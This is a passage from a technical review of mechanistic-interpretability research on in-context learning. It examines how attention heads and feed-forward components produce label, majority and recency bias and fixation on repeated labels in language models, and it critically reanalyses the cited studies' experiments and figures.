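The comparison is uneven because the re-weighted model had trained on four extra labelled examples per class. Putting extra examples in the prompt instead lowered the average to 46.9%, so training made better use of them. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with calibration or with another way of training on the same examples. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, so on film reviews the method fits 2,400 values to eight examples.

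Because β is the same for every test item, within one head it can only correct a constant preference for one label, not separate two similar keys. This fits the table, where accuracy rose by 29 points on film reviews but by only 3 on TREC, the dataset on which Wang and colleagues attributed errors to similar keys. Across heads, however, training can also strengthen those whose attention follows the right class, so the gain doesn't measure label bias alone. The gain also doesn't prove that attention caused the original errors, since a trained correction in one part of a model can make up for a fault in another.

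### Majority bias as a sum of attention weights

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) explains why models favour common and recent labels. In this account, as in Gao and Gao's, a head compares the test item with each demonstration and copies the labels of those that match. The head adds up what it copies from all the demonstrations, so several poor matches can outweigh one good one.

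Suppose a head scores three "positive" demonstrations at 1 each and one "negative" demonstration at 2, because the negative one matches the test item better. After a softmax over the four label words:

```
positive: 3 × e^1 / (3 × e^1 + e^2) = 8.15 / 15.54 = 0.52
negative:     e^2 / (3 × e^1 + e^2) = 7.39 / 15.54 = 0.48
```

The single "negative" gets nearly three times as much attention as any one "positive", but the three "positive" labels together still get more. In general, n equally good matches outweigh a single demonstration unless its score is higher by more than log n, which is 1.10 for three demonstrations. Gao and Gao report that a single label-reading head in Qwen3-4B favours the matching class by only 0.2 to 0.4, so even a modest imbalance in the number of demonstrations per class could outweigh that preference.

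Real heads also attend to other tokens, which adds terms to the denominator. Gao and Gao fitted a formula of this kind to prompts with twelve demonstrations, and it predicted the attention to matching label words to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. On prompts with eighteen demonstrations, the same formula predicted too much attention in more than 90% of the heads, because each head's total attention to the matching labels had stopped growing. The advantage of log n probably levels off in long prompts.

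#### How well the experiments support this

Yu and Ananiadou worked with Llama-7B and GPT-J and used "foo" and "bar" as labels, with two demonstrations of each. In each model they found six heads that favour "foo" and six that favour "bar". They report that switching off these heads cuts accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, which sounds as if the model had lost the ability to do the task. But that average counts only the items whose correct label was the one the missing heads favour:

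| Llama-7B | Correct label "foo" | Correct label "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| "Foo" heads off | almost 0% | 99.2% |
| "Bar" heads off | 99.3% | 35.4% |

Removing the "foo" heads gives Llama-7B a strong label bias. It answers "bar" nearly every time and scores about 50% overall. This result shows that these heads promote particular labels, but it doesn't show that they match the test item to the demonstrations.

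The prompts make matching hard to prove. The test item always belonged to the same class as the last two demonstrations, so a model that repeated the last label would have scored 100%. The model could attend more to those two label words because their demonstrations match the test item well or just because of their position.

To test whether attention drives the choice of label, Yu and Ananiadou swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. Attention to the "foo" positions fell, attention to the "bar" positions rose, and they concluded that this shift was the main reason the answer changed. Their averages for Llama-7B's "bar" heads allow a different reading, in which attention stayed on the same demonstrations while the labels there changed. The percentages imply that these heads gave about 0.37 of their attention to the last two label words and 0.20 to the first two, both before and after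 the swap. The "foo" heads, however, mostly followed the word "foo" to its new position.

Gao and Gao's label exchange in Qwen, described earlier, fits the pattern of the "bar" heads. The values of eight label-reading heads moved the separation by −2.16, in the direction of the change, while their keys moved it by +0.56, in the opposite direction. Recording attention for each demonstration is therefore safer than adding it up for each label when comparing prompts.

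To study majority bias, Yu and Ananiadou removed one "foo" demonstration and found that total attention to "foo" fell and total attention to "bar" rose. The softmax makes this almost inevitable, so the result is little evidence that attention causes the bias. They got better evidence by scaling up what the twelve heads read from the rarer label, in proportion to the imbalance, and adding it to the model's final state. This reduced the effect of the imbalance on accuracy by 29% in Llama-7B and 15% in GPT-J. Most of the effect remained, so either the correction was too weak or much of majority bias arises some other way. Gao and Gao found that the last feed-forward layers in Qwen push towards the most frequent label, which may be one such source.

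### Recency bias and the position of the label

An attention score depends on position as well as content. Llama-7B and GPT-J both rotate their query and key vectors according to each token's position, so the distance between two tokens affects their attention score. If position raises the last label word's score by 0.8 relative to the first, the last one gets e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as much attention when their content matches equally well. Gao and Gao measured a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 between the first and last label words in Qwen, which is again larger than a single head's preference for the matching class.

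Yu and Ananiadou tested this by removing the position effect from the twelve heads. Attention to nearby label words fell and attention to distant ones rose. They then measured how much accuracy varied over four orders of the demonstrations:

| Reduction in variation across orders | Llama-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to label words | 40% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 23% | 11% |

Accuracy became steadier, but much less so than attention, which itself still depended on the order of the demonstrations. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining dependence to earlier layers. Before these heads act, the answer position may already have received more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones, biasing its query vector towards the recent label. They leave this for future work.

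Extra attention to recent labels does not always make the model favour them. In Qwen, the "brake" heads described earlier push against the latest label. With twelve demonstrations, shuffling their order left the average separation unchanged, even though the heads that read label words still attended more to recent ones. Someone looking only at those heads' attention would have predicted a recency bias, but on average the answers don't show one. On half of the prompts, however, shuffling moved the separation by more than 1, so it is worth trying several orders when diagnosing a single wrong answer, even if the model has no recency bias overall.

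### Finding biased components with UniBias

Wang and colleagues summed attention over all the heads in a layer, which can hide a biased head among unbiased ones. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) compare two heads in layer 16 of Llama-2 7B, using a prompt with one positive and one negative film review. Head 29 gave more attention to the last demonstration whatever the test item was, even when the two demonstrations were swapped. Head 19 gave both about the same attention on average, but for 35 of 40 test items it attended more to the demonstration whose label was correct for the test item. These two heads were hand-picked, so they illustrate how recency bias can arise but don't show how much of it arises this way.

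UniBias is a method that searches for heads like the first one and switches them off. It does the same for parts of the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer holds thousands of fixed vectors, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

```
output = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …
```

The vectors v are fixed, but the coefficients m depend on the internal state the layer receives, so they can differ between test items. UniBias uses the logit lens to see which label a vector favours. This method multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix, and the result is interpreted as logits. UniBias also applies it to the output of each attention head at the answer position.

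A head or vector counts as biased if it meets three conditions over a set of test items. It has to raise the label words' logits noticeably, favour some labels over others, and do so by nearly the same amount for every item. The last condition is the important one, as an invented example with two feed-forward vectors shows. Both raise "positive" by 0.2 more than "negative" for each unit of m:

| | Good review | Bad review | Good review | Bad review |
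|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A: coefficient | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Vector A: added to the separation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Vector B: coefficient | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Vector B: added to the separation | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Both vectors favour "positive" by 0.4 on average. Vector A does so for good and bad reviews alike, so removing it takes away an offset. Vector B responds to what the review says, so removing it would make the model worse. UniBias tells them apart by dividing the standard deviation of the coefficients by their mean, which gives 0.04 for A and 0.88 for B.

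The paper's formula for the second condition cannot work as printed, because it adds up each label's deviation from the mean over labels, and these deviations always sum to zero. The formula would make sense with absolute or squared deviations.

Each condition needs a threshold. UniBias tests many combinations of thresholds on 20 labelled examples per class and keeps the one that makes the average label logits most balanced. The search is smaller than the number of combinations suggests, since 80 combinations for the feed-forward vectors produced only four different sets on film reviews. About twice as many unlabelled examples can replace the labelled ones.

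#### What removing them achieves

Zhou, Feng and colleagues tested UniBias on 12 datasets with one demonstration per class. These are the average accuracies, with the better of three calibration methods for each model:

| | Unchanged | Best calibration | UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 67.1% | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.5% | 73.1% | 75.5% |

Removing the biased components also made accuracy steadier. In the tests, changing the demonstrations, their order or the template shifted Llama-2 7B's accuracy by 8 to 26 points before the removal and by less than 4 points afterwards.

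The average gains are modest and uneven. More than 40% of the 13B model's gain comes from one dataset, COPA, where the task is to identify the cause or effect of an event. On film reviews, UniBias raised the 7B model's accuracy from 87.2% to 94.5%, but domain-context calibration, which doesn't change the model's internals, reached 94.2%. The comparison did not include batch calibration.

These gains don't necessarily show that the removed components caused the errors. On film reviews, removing only feed-forward vectors gave 94.2% accuracy, and so did removing only attention heads. Each removal recovered almost all the lost accuracy, but the two kinds of component can't both have been the sole cause of the loss. If a prompt has an offset of 2 towards "positive", removing any component that always adds 2 in that direction restores the balance, wherever the offset came from. The TREC results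 were easier to interpret, because removing heads raised accuracy from 72.9% to 80.7%, while removing feed-forward vectors left it at 73.0%.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues found some components biased on several tasks. When they switched off one common set of heads for six datasets, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method. If this result holds for other models, using a common set could avoid repeating the search for every prompt.

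### Why feed-forward bias escapes an attention-only diagnosis

A feed-forward layer works on each position separately, so the attention weights don't show what it adds to a label's logit at the answer position. Suppose that for the fifth review the attention heads together add 0.5 to the separation and the feed-forward layers subtract 0.9. The separation is then −0.4 and the model outputs "negative", although a map of attention might show the answer position attending mostly to "positive".

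Part of this bias is present before the model reads any prompt. Zhou, Feng and colleagues took the feed-forward vectors in Llama-2 7B that strongly promote a label word and added up their logits, without giving the model any input. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and higher for "good" than for "bad" by a wider margin, but lower for "satisfied" than for "disappointed". The model's zero-shot answers on film reviews leaned in the same directions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only three pairs of words and the sum leaves out the coefficients, which determine how much each vector contributes on real text. Still, it points to a plausible source of the vanilla-label bias described earlier, one that no change to the demonstrations would remove.

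Attention and feed-forward layers can also together cause the same error. On multiple-choice questions without demonstrations, Llama-2 7B chose "A" too often. The feed-forward vectors favoured the letter "A", and one attention head favoured whichever option came first. Since "A" normally comes first, counting answers cannot separate these two biases, but listing the options in the order D, C, B, A would.

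To find out how much of a wrong answer comes from each part, one can split the separation into contributions. The final state is the sum of everything the layers added to it, so

```
separation = Σ (output of component · w) / ρ
```

where the sum covers the token's starting vector and every head and feed-forward layer, w is the difference between the output matrix's entries for "positive" and "negative" (adjusted for the model's final scaling step), and ρ is the overall size of the final state. Gao and Gao checked that this sum matches the model's own separation to within about 0.05. In Qwen with twelve demonstrations, where a positive value favours the right answer, the average separation was 0.68. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, those in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late feed-forward layers −0.11.

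These figures measure what each component writes directly to the answer, even when an earlier component supplied the information. In Qwen, about 40% of what the label-reading heads contribute passes through late feed-forward layers before it reaches the answer, so a large feed-forward contribution may be relayed from the demonstrations. Gao and Gao found no such relay in Llama-3.2-3B. Repeating the calculation with other reviews, and once without demonstrations, helps distinguish bias from relayed information. If the feed-forward contribution is about −0.9 in every run, it is a bias that attention cannot explain, but if it appears only with these four demonstrations, it must depend on something that attention brought to the answer position.

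## When the answer is confined to the labels shown

The demonstrations in the film prompt include both possible answers. If all four were labeled "negative", the model might answer "negative" to any review, including "Slow to start, but I loved the ending". Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, calls this fixation and claims more broadly that a model treats the words in the label position as a complete list of permitted answers. If so, some errors occur because a label is missing from the prompt. Leave-one-out scores and attention maps cannot reveal this because they only cover what is in the prompt.

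### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Liu tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads a short description and names the animal, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". The other three tasks use positive/negative, hot/cold and big/small as labels. Each prompt has eight demonstrations. In one condition, all eight have the label that is wrong for the test item, such as "cat" when the test item describes a dog. In the control, the labels are balanced.

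| Accuracy on dog descriptions | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

An answer counts as right if "dog" gets a higher probability than "cat". Liu left out descriptions of cats because a model that always gives "cat" the higher probability would get them right whatever they said. Such a model scores 0% on descriptions of dogs alone but would score 50% over both classes. Reversing the labels caused the same collapse in accuracy, and the three models that Liu tested on all four tasks scored below 15% on each task.

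The right-hand column weakens the comparison. Four of the six models score only 51% to 60% with balanced labels, and their results vary widely (±39 points for Llama-3.2-1B). A model could average 51% on dog descriptions by doing the task badly, or by always answering "dog" with some demonstration orders and always answering "cat" with others. Liu reports that three of the models reach 90% to 100% accuracy without demonstrations, so balanced demonstrations may have reduced accuracy too. Qwen3-8B gives the clearest evidence. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives the gap between the two conditions for Pythia-1B as 56, 64 and 80 points in different places.

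Liu also varied how many of the eight labels were "cat". Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% with seven and 0% with eight. The eighth "cat" replaces the only remaining "dog", which removes the right answer from the labels, so the drop is not necessarily a threshold effect of the number of "cat" labels. One "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. The 42% average could therefore combine prompts where "dog" came late with prompts where it came early.

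Liu recommends ending every prompt with a correctly labelled demonstration that differs from the rest. But a model that merely repeats the last label would also go from 0% to 100% on dog descriptions, so anyone who tries this should check that the model still recognises cats.

Contextual calibration, which subtracts the model's preference on an empty test item, raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0% to 60%. Balanced demonstrations gave this model only 56% in the main comparison, so calibration may have recovered most of the available accuracy, although Liu treats the missing 40 points as fixation that calibration cannot remove. The separations for dogs and cats probably still differed, but a shared offset towards "cat" hid the difference, as in many of Guo and Yuan's collapsed prompts. A shared offset can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on a negation task stayed at 0% after calibration.

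### Labels that the prompt leaves out

The claim that the labels shown act as a list of permitted answers rests mainly on tests with nonsense labels. When all eight demonstrations carried the label "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When Liu drew the labels from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", these five words together received a probability of 42% to 67%, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the labels shown sharply limit the answer.

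The boundary is less sharp than that, because between 33% and 58% of the probability went to words outside the five. "Dog" may also have had almost no probability before the demonstrations were added. In a version of the task with four animals, the right answer had a probability of at most 0.2% before Liu added any demonstrations, yet the models ranked it above the other three animals for 80% to 95% of the test items. So the nonsense labels may have failed to raise the probability of "dog" rather than lowered it. If "dog" has a probability of 0.15% and "cat" has 0.01%, the separation is log 15, or about 2.7, and the model can still tell dogs from cats. Liu does not report the separation for this condition.

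The version with four animals is a better test, because Liu could leave out one label while the other three still suggested the category. With all eight labels the same, accuracy fell to 0% in the three models tested, from 78% to 92% with balanced labels. With "cat", "bird" and "fish" shown but not "dog", the results on dog descriptions were much more varied:

| | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
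|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", all four labels shown | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| Probability of "dog", "dog" left out | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| Accuracy, "dog" left out | 1% | 44% | 46% |

Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B almost half the time chose a label that was not in the prompt. Leaving a label out made it much less likely to be chosen, but only Pythia-1B behaved as if it had to choose from the labels shown.

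Liu also tried demonstrations with the two-word labels "very positive" and "very negative", which raised the probability that the answer began with "very" from under 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. When all eight labels were "very positive", the probability of "positive" after "very" was 80% to 86%, and when all were "very negative", it was 5% to 17%. When the demonstrations used "positive" alone, the models almost never wrote "very". Copying would produce the same result, since "very" never followed the template in those demonstrations, so the result does not prove Liu's conclusion that the models adopt a template instead of copying words.

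### Activation patching

To find where the wrong answer enters, Liu used activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers.
2. Run the first prompt and store its internal states.
3. Run the second prompt, but overwrite one state, such as a head's output, with the stored one.
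4. Measure how far the answer moves towards that of the first prompt.
5. Repeat for other layers, positions or heads.

Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" can reveal where a model handles the landmark, but not where it handles the language, since both prompts are in English. Attention blocking is less selective, because blocking a link removes all the information it carries.

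Liu's prompts differed in their demonstrations and ended with the same test item. From the run with balanced labels, Liu copied the output of the attention heads at the answer position in layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. In the run with eight "cat" labels, this raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431. With balanced labels it was 0.443. The share of the gap that a patch closes is its recovery:

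```
recovery = (patched − all "cat") / (balanced − all "cat")
         = (0.431 − 0.048) / (0.443 − 0.048)
         = 0.383 / 0.395 ≈ 0.97
```

Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a confidence interval of 84% to 112%. This differs slightly from 97% because Liu calculates the recovery for each test item and then averages, which generally gives a different result from taking the ratio of the averages.

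Some of this recovery is unavoidable, as it was in Gao and Gao's label exchange. The demonstrations can affect the answer position only through attention, so copying the attention output there in all 16 layers would recover 100% in any transformer. However, three layers are nearly enough here, which is unusual. Liu tried all 560 sets of three layers, and they recovered 18% on average. Only 1.4% of the sets recovered more than 80%, and layer 7 was in each of the ten best.

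The patch may also only make "dog" available as an answer, without restoring the ability to tell dogs from cats, since the copied output comes from a run with balanced labels, which contains several "dog" labels. Liu's measurements cannot rule this out, because every test item was a dog. One could test this by applying the same patch when the test item is a cat. If "dog" gains just as much, the patch restores a missing option. If it gains much less, the patch also carries information about the animal.

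#### Probability or separation?

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference between the labels' logits more than probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a label's logit can raise that label's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The same distortion affects Liu's results for single heads. The best head recovered 16.7% of the gap, which corresponds to raising the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to about 0.114. On a log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), it rises from −2.99 to −2.05. The balanced run is at −0.23, so the head covers about 34% of the distance, twice the share measured in probabilities.

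The separation can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong label's logit and look like an improvement. Checking each label's logit separately guards against this.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Liu next ranked all 128 heads in Pythia-1B by their recovery and patched the best ones together:

| Heads patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
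| 8 | 129.8% |

Four heads, from layers 7, 8 and 10, were nearly enough to restore the balanced result. But when Liu set the outputs of selected heads to zero, the fixation remained and the probability of "dog" stayed near zero.

Restoring and removing a component answer different questions. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that feed into an answer:

| | Copy A from the good run into the bad run | Copy A from the bad run into the good run |
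|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | nothing changes | the answer breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | the answer recovers | nothing changes |

Copying a component's activation from the good run into the bad one, called denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether it is necessary. When either of two components is enough on its own, noising one at a time misses both, just as leave-one-out misses redundant demonstrations.

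#### Self-repair

A component can also seem unnecessary because later parts of the model compensate when it is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this in several models, including Pythia-1B. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

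Up to about 30% of the repair comes from the final scaling step, which divides the state by its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the scaling step amplifies everything else. Repair can also come from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

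Liu suggests that self-repair explains why the ablation failed. Self-repair may have contributed, but Rushing and Nanda found that it is usually incomplete, so it should reduce an ablation's effect more often than eliminate it.

Liu's test has more basic problems. The results section describes switching off two heads picked out by a different method, but the discussion refers to the four heads that recovered 87.6%. Only one of the two is among those four, and the other isn't in the top eight. The test also measured the wrong thing, the probability of "dog". If "dog" has almost no probability without demonstrations, removing all their influence would leave it near zero too. The probability of "cat", or the separation, would show whether the fixation had weakened.

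The ablation lowered accuracy with balanced labels too, so the heads do more than cause fixation. Setting outputs to zero also disturbs the scaling step more than other replacements do, so Rushing and Nanda advise against it. A better test would be to copy the four heads' outputs from the run with eight "cat" labels into the balanced run and see whether the model then mostly answers "cat".

### Does the model know the right answer earlier on?

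Liu found the two ablated heads with direct logit attribution, which splits the separation described in the previous section into contributions from each component. The heads raised the logit for "cat" relative to "dog" by 0.80 and 0.75.

This method misses indirect effects, and it can also attribute an effect to a component when later layers cancel that effect. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model and found a first-layer head whose output was almost entirely removed by later heads. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". This apparent preference was just as strong when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. They recommend checking such results with activation patching. In Liu's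 case, patching confirmed one of the two heads as the most effective single head but did not confirm the other head's effect.

The logit lens, which UniBias applied to single heads and feed-forward vectors, also works on the whole internal state. Applying it after each layer shows which answer scores highest at that point. The lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last one, which is often untrue. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the most recent input word.

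An alternative, the tuned lens, first passes each layer's state through a transformation trained to make the result match the model's final output as closely as possible. In a small exploratory test with one-word labels, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that switching to the tuned lens changed the results much. But neither lens shows that the model uses the answer the lens reveals.

Liu applied the ordinary logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly every dog description, even with eight "cat" labels in the prompt. By layer 14, it did so for 0% of them. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

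However, with balanced labels the share also fell, from about 100% to 49%. If the middle layers contained the right answer, the model would have discarded it about half the time even with correct demonstrations. A simpler possibility is that the lens is biased toward "dog" in those layers whatever the test item is, which would produce a reading of 100% on dog descriptions.

Liu replies that any bias in the lens affects both conditions equally. That supports the comparison between conditions, but not the claim that the middle layers encode the correct answer. Liu also offers patching in the same model as independent support, but it shows that attention in certain layers affects the answer, not that an earlier layer encoded the correct one. A simple check would be to apply the lens to descriptions of cats. If the same layers favour "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, Liu's account becomes much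 more convincing.

### Is a constant answer a reasonable inference?

Eight identical labels are real evidence that the right answer is always the same. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, provide a way to make this precise. They propose that a model has learned many "concepts", or ways of generating text, and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. For a list of separate concepts, the prediction is

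```
P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)
```

where c runs over the concepts. The better a concept explains the demonstrations, the more weight it gets.

Suppose there are only two concepts, "name the animal" and "always write cat", that the model initially assigns the first 1,000 times the probability of the second, and that each label is correct 95% of the time under "name the animal". If all eight demonstrations describe cats and are labelled "cat", the labels have a probability of 0.95⁸, or 0.66, under "name the animal" and 1 under "always write cat". The odds still favour "name the animal" by about 660 to 1, so the model should recognise a dog. If four of the demonstrations instead describe dogs but are still labelled "cat", the probability under "name the animal" falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.05⁴, or about 0.000005. The odds are then about 200 to 1 in favour of "always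 write cat", and "cat" is the reasonable answer.

Whether fixation counts as an error of inference therefore depends on which animals the demonstrations describe, and Liu does not say which animals are described in the prompts with eight "cat" labels. The sharp drop between seven and eight "cat" labels is also consistent with Bayesian inference, because a single "dog" label rules out "always write cat".

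Liu accepts that identical labels support a constant answer but argues that two other results don't fit the Bayesian account. The first involves varied nonsense labels, which Liu argues match no coherent concept, so the model should fall back on sensible answers such as "dog". But a model could have learned a broad concept such as "one of these words follows the colon", which would explain the prompt better than "name the animal" does. Also, Xie and colleagues assume that the model learned the prompt's concept in training. If nonsense labels violate that assumption, their theorem doesn't apply to them.

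Liu's second argument is that no Bayesian calculation would compute the right answer and then discard it. The argument depends on the logit lens result, which has the problems described above. The Bayesian account also concerns which answers a model gives, and does not specify what its middle layers should contain.

Stronger evidence against the Bayesian account comes from work, summarised in *AutoElicit* (2024), showing that language models violate the martingale property. A model has this property if its predictions stay the same on average as it adds examples drawn from those predictions. Bayesian learning requires this whenever the order of the examples carries no information. Liu's finding that one "dog" demonstration matters at the end but not at the start also seems to count against the Bayesian account. It is weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' version, though, because models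 they trained on artificial data were also sensitive to order.

### Reinforcement by repetition

A simpler explanation is that repeating a pattern makes a model more likely to continue it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then used sentences of random tokens in which only two tokens stayed the same from one sentence to the next. After several repetitions, the probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when it directly followed the first, and to 0.2 when other tokens stood between them.

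Reinforcement could explain Liu's results without a list of permitted answers. Repeating "cat" eight times after a colon strengthens one link. Using five nonsense words divides the effect among them, and in Liu's experiment each received about 8% to 13% of the probability. Liu argues that copying cannot explain this result because there is no single word to copy, but reinforcement can strengthen several words at once. An unseen label can also win when other factors favor it, as "dog" did in two of the three models when Liu showed only the other animals.

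Yan and colleagues tested how repeated labels affect multiple-choice questions with LLaMA-65B. They rearranged the options in the demonstrations so that "D" was always the correct answer:

| Accuracy by correct answer | No demonstrations | Five ordinary demonstrations | Five demonstrations, all "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "D" | 52.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| "A", "B" or "C" | 63.4% | 64.4% | 58.1% |

Identical labels produced a clear bias here, but a much weaker one than Liu's collapse to 0%. LLaMA-65B is much larger than Liu's models, and it was given five demonstrations instead of eight. Each test question also listed all four options, so no label was missing from the prompt. No one seems to have tested which of these differences matters, but the last is easy to test. If a model keeps answering "negative", one can add "positive or negative?" to the test item and check whether the separation recovers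 for good reviews while staying negative for bad ones.

The repeated link can also involve wording outside the template. Yan and colleagues added a phrase such as "Please kindly provide your answer." to every test question and to demonstrations whose answer was "D". With one demonstration, accuracy on questions whose answer was "D" was 63.6% with the phrase and 59.7% without it, even though the phrase had made these questions harder when there were no demonstrations. Someone diagnosing an unexpected label should therefore look for wording that the test item shares with only some of the demonstrations.

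Yan and colleagues also found a likely mechanism for the effect. When they stopped each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one just before it, reinforcement between adjacent tokens became about ten times weaker. This fits how induction heads find a match, which requires each token to carry information about the one before it. In the film prompt, the same test would block attention from each "negative" to the colon before it. If repetition causes the error, the pull towards "negative" should weaken for both good and bad reviews.

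## When one wrong demonstration outweighs the correct ones

Repeating a false pattern makes a model more likely to follow it, but a model can also follow an error that appears in only one demonstration. Research on false demonstrations began with prompts in which every label is wrong, and several of its methods also apply to single errors.

### When every label is false

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested 11 language models on 14 text classification datasets. Eight were pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and three were instruction-tuned versions of these. They also used a toy task called Unnatural, in which the model classifies words as animals, sports or vegetables. They created false prompts by permuting the labels consistently, so every sport might be labeled "animal", every animal "vegetable"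 and every vegetable "sport".

With two labels, an answer counted as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. A constant preference for one label therefore cannot explain the results. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half of the labels were permuted.

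A model might lose accuracy because it imitates the false labels, or because the demonstrations confuse it and it answers at random. These would look the same in the film prompt, which has only one wrong answer. Halawi and colleagues used nine datasets with more than two labels and counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the permutation assigned to the test item. This rate doubled across 40 demonstrations, which suggests that the model was imitating the false labels.

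They then applied the logit lens after each layer. Accuracy was similar with true and false labels in the early layers. It began to fall with false labels around a depth they call the critical layer, but kept rising with true ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap between the two accuracies reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With false labels, GPT-J's 16th layer gave more accurate answers than its last layer on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B's 19th layer did so on all 14. They call this decline in the later layers "overthinking".

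This is better evidence than Liu's logit lens result, because Halawi and colleagues tested all classes and corrected for any constant bias towards one label. Belrose and colleagues later found overthinking in other models with the tuned lens. The effect depends on the template, since it appeared with only 10 of the 15 templates Halawi and colleagues tried on film reviews.

The accuracy of the middle layers seems to come from the meaning of the label words. When the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", decoding from those layers did no better than chance. So the model may first answer from what it already associates with "positive", and use the labels in the demonstrations only in later layers.

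### Heads that copy false labels

To find out which late components do the damage, Halawi and colleagues switched off either the attention heads or the feed-forward layers after a chosen depth. These are the average accuracies with permuted labels, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| | Nothing off | Late heads off | Late feed-forward layers off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
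| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for the whole effect. The gain in GPT2-XL is smaller, and GPT-NeoX shows no clear gain from removing anything.

The search for individual heads used a prefix-matching score, which is high for a head that attends to the labels of earlier inputs from the test item's class:

```
score = (attention to labels of same-class inputs)
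      − (attention to labels of other inputs) / (number of labels − 1)
```

If the test item is "beet" and a head gives 0.5 of its attention to labels that follow vegetables and 0.2 to labels that follow sports or animals, its score is 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. Heads with high scores appeared mostly around and after the critical layer. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random sets of five heads averaged a difference close to zero. Halawi and colleagues call the high-scoring heads "false induction heads".

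Setting the outputs of these five heads to zero reduced the gap between true and false prompts by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, and accuracy with correct labels fell by 1.3 points. Removing random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads using Unnatural alone, so the heads do something similar across quite different tasks. But most of the gap remained, and for prompts with half of their labels permuted, the reduction was only 15%. They note that they may have missed some of the responsible components, or that zeroing a head may itself harm the model.

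The word "false" fits the labels these heads copy better than the heads themselves. A head that finds earlier inputs of the same class and copies their labels would help if those labels were right, much like the label-reading heads that Gao and Gao found. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) also report in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that influential heads often simultaneously promote what the context contains and what the model remembers from training.

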